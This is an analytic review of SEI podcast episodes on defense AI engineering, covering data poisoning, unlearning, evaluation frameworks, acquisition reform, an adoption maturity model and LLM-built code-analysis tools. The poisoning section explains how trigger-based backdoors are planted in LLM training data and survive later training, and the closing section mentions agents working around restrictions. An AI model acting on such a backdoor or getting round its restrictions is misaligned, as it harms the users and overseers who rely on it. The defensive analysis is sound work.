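AIR relies on the data it receives being sound. AI security researchers Julie Lawler and James Cunningham discussed attackers who tamper with that data in an episode released on June 4, 2026. The Software Engineering Institute (2026) described data poisoning as an attack whose damage is difficult to repair, and listed chain-of-custody controls among the emerging defenses.

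Poisoning works because a model is trained to reproduce patterns in its data, including patterns that an attacker put there. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as the mark on the stop signs in the SEI's 2023 script. In an LLM, the trigger can be a rare phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally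 otherwise.

Model size made almost no difference. The attack worked on every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset, when they trained existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

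The gibberish attack is fairly harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the threat to agents. Backdoors planted in the initial training data survived three later stages of clean training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training did weaken a backdoor, but slowly.

The obvious repair is to delete the poisoned data and retrain from scratch, but this is expensive for a large model and works only if the owner finds all or nearly all of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any left behind can put the backdoor into the new model too.

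Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model without retraining it. Ideally, the result is the same as if the model had never been trained on them (*Delta-Influence*, 2024). Most unlearning research began with privacy, where the owner knows exactly which records to remove. A company whose training data has been poisoned often doesn't know which examples are bad. Even when it does, unlearning may fail. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data and still found that the results varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

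Unlearning can still help when owners have found only some of the poisoned data. A method Schoepf and Foster designed for this case reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41 percent, from 5.68 percent with an earlier method. The SEI's statement that retraining and unlearning are "not always viable or effective" seems about right.

That makes prevention more attractive. A chain of custody for data records where each item came from, who handled it and whether anybody changed it. Government guidance summarized by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) recommends provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for datasets from third parties. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a stricter technical version, in which a program calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. The program then combines the hashes into one fingerprint for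 the whole dataset, and a digital signature shows who vouched for it.

Such controls should work well against someone who alters data after its owner has collected it. If an intruder relabels the stop signs in a vehicle maker's collection, the fingerprints no longer match. After an attack, an analyst who finds one poisoned file can use the records to trace which models trained on it and what else came from the same source.

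They are much weaker against the attack that Souly and colleagues studied. An attacker who publishes a poisoned web page doesn't need to break into anything. The page is already poisoned when the crawler collects it, so a perfect chain of custody shows only that nobody changed it afterward. A developer could refuse all anonymous web text, but would then lose much of the material that LLMs learn from.

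The developer can also filter the text, but this is hard because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to compromise the model. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 poisoned documents and the model is safe if no more than 100 get through. The filter then has to catch 99 percent of them, or 99.9 percent if the attacker plants 100,000. This is why *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need to find nearly all the poison. The attacker may also lose documents because crawlers miss pages or routine quality filters discard them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much planted text survives those stages, a question earlier research had neglected.

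The SEI's advice therefore suits an organization that trains a model on data it collects itself, such as drone images. It is less useful to an agency that downloads an LLM somebody else trained on much of the web. For that case, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends monitoring what the deployed agent does. The restricted email tool from the STPA example would also help, because it blocks the message whether the bad instruction came from a web page or a backdoor.

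### What to measure besides accuracy

A week after the data poisoning episode, Violet Turri of the SEI's AI Division discussed evaluation on the podcast. Her team developed the Expanding Large Language Model Metrics (ELM) library, which is meant to replace ad hoc evaluation with a repeatable framework that teams can extend. In ad hoc evaluation, a team might try a few prompts and accept the model if the answers look good. The team then can't tell whether a new version of the LLM is better or worse. A repeatable evaluation uses the same questions, settings and scoring rules each time, so the results are comparable.

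The SEI's description of the episode doesn't make clear what ELM measures beyond accuracy. It names no individual metric and reports no results. It says that the library draws on best practices for LLM evaluation and benchmarking, but Schulker found in 2024 that the existing metrics missed security risks. A team would still have to decide which losses matter to it and check that its chosen metrics cover them.

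The September 2026 episode covers a quality model for machine learning components, which builds on Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), an open-source process and tool that researchers from the SEI and the US Army AI Integration Center presented in March 2025. The Software Engineering Institute (2025) introduced MLTE to address problems that models commonly have when developers integrate them into working systems. For instance, an image classifier may be 96 percent accurate in the laboratory but too slow for a drone or too large for its memory.

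Often the model's developers never learned about those limits, because they belong to another team or another company. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, wanted to give both sides a common list of things to discuss and test. They started with 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two studies, and merged the duplicates into 80 groups. They then kept those that a developer can test on the component itself. This excluded, for example, whether a product can share a computer with other products without disturbing them, which only a test of the whole system can show. Further sorting left 30 attributes in seven categories:

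| Category | One of its attributes | What a tester might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | Monitorability | Does the component produce data that would reveal declining performance? |
| Confidence | Functional correctness | Is it accurate enough for this system? |
| Consistency | Repeatability | Do equivalent inputs give equivalent results? |
| Continued operation | Time behavior | Does the answer arrive in time? |
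| Maintenance and evolution | Retrainability | Can the team produce a new version from new data? |
| Responsible AI | Fairness | Are the results biased against certain groups? |
| Security and privacy | Resistance | Can it withstand malicious use? |

Accuracy is only part of functional correctness, which is one of the 30 attributes. MLTE now uses the list to help developers and system owners agree on requirements. It also has a catalog of reusable test code, organized by attribute, with at least one example for each. A developer who learns that the drone needs an answer within half a second can look under time behavior for a test to adapt.

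Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners. When they asked which properties people test or should test, about 19 percent of the answers concerned predictive quality, mainly accuracy, while latency and bias each accounted for about 6 percent. All 22 practitioners agreed that considering quality attributes uncovers more problems, of more kinds, earlier. They rated reliability among the most important attributes and resistance as the hardest to test.

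The survey supports the claim that testers concentrate on accuracy. It is weaker evidence for the quality model, because it collected opinions from a small, invited group and didn't compare projects that did and didn't use the model. Lewis and colleagues plan a larger evaluation and a study of people using the quality model within MLTE.

The list also doesn't set passing scores. MLTE can prompt a team to agree on a maximum response time, but someone has to know what the mission requires to choose that limit. Scalability is one of the SEI's three qualities of AI engineering and was among the ten properties that respondents mentioned most, but the researchers left it out because they consider it a property of the whole system. They also left out data quality, which they plan to cover in a separate model. For now, a component could pass a test for every attribute on the list and still contain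 a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

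## 2025 and 2026: bringing AI into defense work

Tests like these are useful only if buyers of military AI ask for them and leave time to run them. Several episodes from late 2025 onward deal with buying and adopting AI. The SEI released a half-hour interview with Matthew Gaston, head of its AI Division, on September 29, 2025. Gaston spent a decade at the National Security Agency and has built AI systems for government and industry, according to *Dr. Matt Gaston*, a profile by INSA, an intelligence and national security association.

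The Software Engineering Institute's *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities* (2025) introduces the interview with the premise that AI has limitations "in challenging operational settings". It doesn't list them, but the drone projects in other episodes suggest some of the difficulties. A drone's onboard computer is small, the ground may look nothing like the training images, and an enemy may be trying to fool the model.

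Gaston and the interviewer, Matthew Butkovic, also discussed testing, the importance of hands-on experience with AI, and why the government needs to keep working with industry. Hands-on experience helps buyers because sales demonstrations seldom show failures. An officer who has used an LLM every day for a month has probably caught it inventing a fact, and will ask the vendor how often that happens. The government works with industry mostly out of necessity, since companies build the strongest models. But the seller usually knows far more about a model's faults than the agency buying it, so the agency needs its own way to check the model.

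### Buying faster, testing less

On November 7, 2025, the U.S. Department of War published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, a plan to buy almost everything faster. One of the plan's aims is to put the acquisition system on a wartime footing, with a mandate to "accept more risk".

The biggest change for AI is in how the department handles requirements. Under the old approach, detailed specifications could keep a company from bidding. The department now wants to describe an operational problem, let companies demonstrate their solutions, and buy whatever meets the need sooner, even if it misses some requirements. New portfolio acquisition executives will each run a group of related programs and have more freedom to move money and to give up a requirement for an earlier delivery. The U.S. Department of War issued three memorandums alongside the strategy, including one on how the services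 jointly set requirements.

The individual services will oversee testing for most programs, which reduces the role of the Pentagon's central test office. The department expects to do less testing overall, partly because computer models of a weapon should reveal design faults early. Technical experts who help certify systems will report to the program leaders they support, who will rate their work. The department also hopes to pay awards to managers whose risks turn out well.

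Eileen Wrubel interviewed Carol Smith and Brigid O'Hearn about buying AI under this strategy in an episode released on January 29, 2026. In introducing the episode, the Software Engineering Institute added the condition that getting AI to warfighters "requires disciplined AI Engineering". O'Hearn's biography in O'Hearn's *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* credits O'Hearn with influencing the department's software modernization strategy, so listeners shouldn't expect an outsider's critique.

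In a 2025 paper on acquiring AI, Smith described the goal as systems that people can understand, that make those people more effective, and that reduce overall risk or at least don't increase it. She called current acquisition guidance a strong foundation but said it was not sufficient.

For example, a vendor might show that its tool for marking vehicles in drone footage is 97 percent accurate. A buyer with Smith's goals would still need to watch analysts use it to find problems that a test of the model alone would not reveal. The analysts might spend so long checking false alarms that they finish later than before. They might also stop looking at the parts of the picture that the tool leaves unmarked, which would be a new risk.

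The department has good reasons to hurry. In 2012 the SEI cited 81 months as the time a Pentagon information system could take, and an AI model chosen at the start of such a project would be long out of date by the end. Delay is also dangerous because troops have to use the old equipment in the meantime. Much of what the department wants to cut, such as the long studies of alternatives that precede a program, isn't testing. It would replace these studies with experiments and demonstrations, and a buyer may well learn more about an AI system from a month with real users than from a two-year study.

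But AI is poorly suited to some of the savings the department has in mind. Engineers can simulate much of a missile's flight because they know the physics. Nobody has equations that predict how an image classifier will respond to an unfamiliar scene, or what a poisoned LLM will do when it encounters its trigger, so a buyer depends heavily on tests. Developers also have to repeat those tests whenever they retrain the model. In the webinar *Current Guidance for Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, Sparrow and Jordan (2025), who contributed to a guidebook on testing AI, started from the view that rigorous testing matters more as the department adopts AI faster. The incentives are also worrying, because an engineer who wants another month of tests may have to ask a boss who is hoping for an award for early delivery.

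The department does promise better test ranges, more automated software testing and more people who run tests instead of managing them. The strategy also includes the principle that speed must not compromise technical excellence. A lot depends on which tests program leaders drop. A light process seems reasonable for an LLM that drafts supply reports, because a clerk can catch its errors and the agency can switch it off, but it would be reckless for a model that helps choose targets. Some missed requirements also matter more than others. A drone model that runs a little slowly may be tolerable, but if it produces no data on its own performance, its owner can't tell when it stops working well.

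### A scale for adopting AI

On March 2, 2026, the SEI released an interview about the AI Adoption Maturity Model with Ipek Ozkaya, who leads its work on AI-native software engineering. The SEI developed the model with the consulting firm Accenture. Like the SEI's Capability Maturity Model Integration, the model is a scale for judging organizations, but it measures how well they adopt AI.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations* describes a framework with eight dimensions: strategy, staff and culture, workflow redesign, risk governance, data, engineering, operations and the organization's wider ecosystem. Each dimension contains capabilities that an organization should be able to perform and sustain. An assessment determines which capabilities the organization has achieved and therefore which of five levels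 it has reached: exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled or future-ready.

A supply agency with clean data and good programmers might do well on data and engineering. But if forty of its teams had each bought a chatbot and nobody knew which ones could read personnel files, it would do badly on risk and governance. It would also do badly on workflow if clerks still retyped the chatbots' answers into old forms. The agency would learn that it should fix these problems before buying a better chatbot.

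Bosch Global Software Technologies, a subsidiary of the German company Bosch, took part in a pilot. Srinivasulu Nasam, its head of enterprise AI transformation, said the assessment showed where the company was succeeding and where it might need to pay more attention, gave it a baseline for planning investments, and confirmed that it was moving in the right direction. The university's announcement doesn't give Bosch's level or describe anything the company changed because of the assessment, so Nasam's comments are closer to a customer's endorsement than a test of the assessment.

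The developers interviewed more than two dozen executives, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and reviewed more than 100 existing maturity efforts, about three dozen of them in depth. They concluded that the existing models lacked measurable criteria, defined practices inconsistently and adapted poorly to rapid advances in AI. This research helps justify what the model covers, but learning whether organizations at higher levels get more out of AI would require following a group of them for several years. Accenture also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice to companies that want to adopt AI.

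### The 95 percent figure

The Software Engineering Institute explained the need for such a model by citing "a recent MIT report" suggesting that 95 percent of organizations see no returns on their generative AI investments. In its announcement, the university instead said that 95 percent of companies report "little or no return" from their AI efforts.

These are different claims. A company that spends $1 million and gets $100,000 back has had some return, so only the second version would count it. The second version also covers all AI, including older systems such as fraud detection, and relies on what companies report, which may be a manager's impression. Neither text explains how the MIT researchers defined a return, how long they waited for one or how they chose the organizations. The percentage means little without those details, because a project that began six months earlier could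 be a failure under one definition and unfinished under another.

Even an accurate figure wouldn't show why the returns were missing. The SEI often blames mismatched expectations and poor implementation, "not the technology itself". That's plausible, and a maturity model can address such problems. But the number of disappointed companies would look the same if the AI models weren't good enough for the work. The description's other statistic, that only 8 percent of companies are scaling AI across the enterprise, comes from Accenture, which helped develop the maturity model.

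### Analyzing classified code without showing it to an LLM

Classified code, like the secret documents in the Mayflower project, can't be given to public LLMs. It normally has to stay on computers that the agency controls, often with no internet connection. Ryan Karl and John Robert discussed a way around this in the August 6, 2026 episode. Karl, Hindka and colleagues had published the method in 2025 in *Accelerating Verification and Software Standards Testing (AVASST) with Large Language Models (LLMs)*.

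Analysts usually check code by reading it and by running static analysis tools, which look for faults in a program without executing it. Reading is slow, and the tools can miss serious faults. Many failed to detect Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that affected more than half a million web servers. Karl and colleagues use an LLM to help write better tools:

1. A developer gives a public LLM unclassified material, such as a published government standard or open-source code.
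2. The LLM helps the developer design and write an analysis tool.
3. People test the tool and put it through the security review required for the classified system.
4. Analysts run the tool on the classified code, with no LLM involved.

The company that operates the LLM therefore never receives the classified code. The method also lets an organization write checks for its own unusual rules, which off-the-shelf tools tend not to cover.

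The team built two tools this way. One lets analysts add small checkers for particular government requirements. The other, FlowFusion, helps them trace safety-critical data through a program. When an altitude reading enters an aircraft's software, for example, FlowFusion shows where that value goes and which other values it influences, on top of a map of which functions call which. Analysts need the map because a condition unrelated to the altitude can still determine whether the program uses it.

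Five of the institute's analysts tested FlowFusion. They answered nine questions about one program by hand, then the same nine about a second, similarly complex program with the tool. The median time saved per question was 38.52 percent, and the median gain in accuracy was 10 percent. Altogether they saved about 1.3 hours in an experiment that took 6.75 hours. Accuracy or efficiency fell on two questions, which required them to combine FlowFusion with their ordinary tools.

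Karl and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the analysts may have been faster the second time because they had practiced. The experiment also compared FlowFusion with manual work, so it can't show what the LLM contributed. A programmer could have written the same tool without one, and the researchers only "speculate" that the LLM made development faster and cheaper. The 10 percent is an improvement over manual work, not a measure of how often answers obtained with the tool are right.

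One remaining risk is that the LLM makes a mistake in a checker, which may then give the analyst a clean report on faulty code. An attacker who had poisoned the LLM could try to cause such a mistake. Human review is the main safeguard, but Karl and colleagues say it's unclear whether this is always adequate. An organization's questions to a public LLM could also reveal what it is working on. The paper leaves aside whether the organization's internet address could identify it.

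The researchers also tried running an open LLM inside a classified space, but it lagged well behind the online models. Their paper dates from 2024, and the best open models are now only some months behind the leading ones. An agency that can afford the hardware may find it simpler to let a local model read the code directly. But the best open models are Chinese, which may rule them out for a US defense agency.

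### What the 2026 episodes leave out

The Software Engineering Institute released at least 15 episodes from January to October 2026, and eight of them concern AI, judging by their titles and descriptions. Five are about buying, adopting or checking AI systems: the episodes on acquisition, the maturity model, data poisoning, LLM evaluation and the quality model. Two others are about using AI to find faults in ordinary software. One is the episode on classified code, and the other, from February, concerns programs that keep using memory after they have released it. Its introduction describes a flaw of this kind in the Redis database that let attackers with a login run their own code remotely. The eighth, from July 31, is *Data-Driven Defense: Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*.

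The remaining seven cover cloud network logs, the cybersecurity reserve, Paul Nielsen's career, firmware, coordination between teams, software-defined warfare and software maintenance after delivery.

None of the titles or published descriptions mentions autonomous agents that act against their instructions, or the particular dangers of the most capable models. Guests may have raised either subject in conversation, and the title of the July 31 episode is broad enough to include both. The data poisoning episode comes closest, but it covers bad behavior caused by an attacker, whereas an agent can work around a restriction to finish its task without an attacker being involved.

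The institute has mentioned agents outside the podcast. When it advertised a June 2026 session on the maturity model in a separate series, *SEI Webcasts*, it referred to "novel security and governance risks introduced by agentic AI approaches". The podcast may omit the subject because it usually interviews SEI staff about their own projects, most of which help customers use models that somebody else built. But those customers will have to decide what an agent may do, and the restricted email tool from the STPA example would also limit an agent that disobeyed its instructions.
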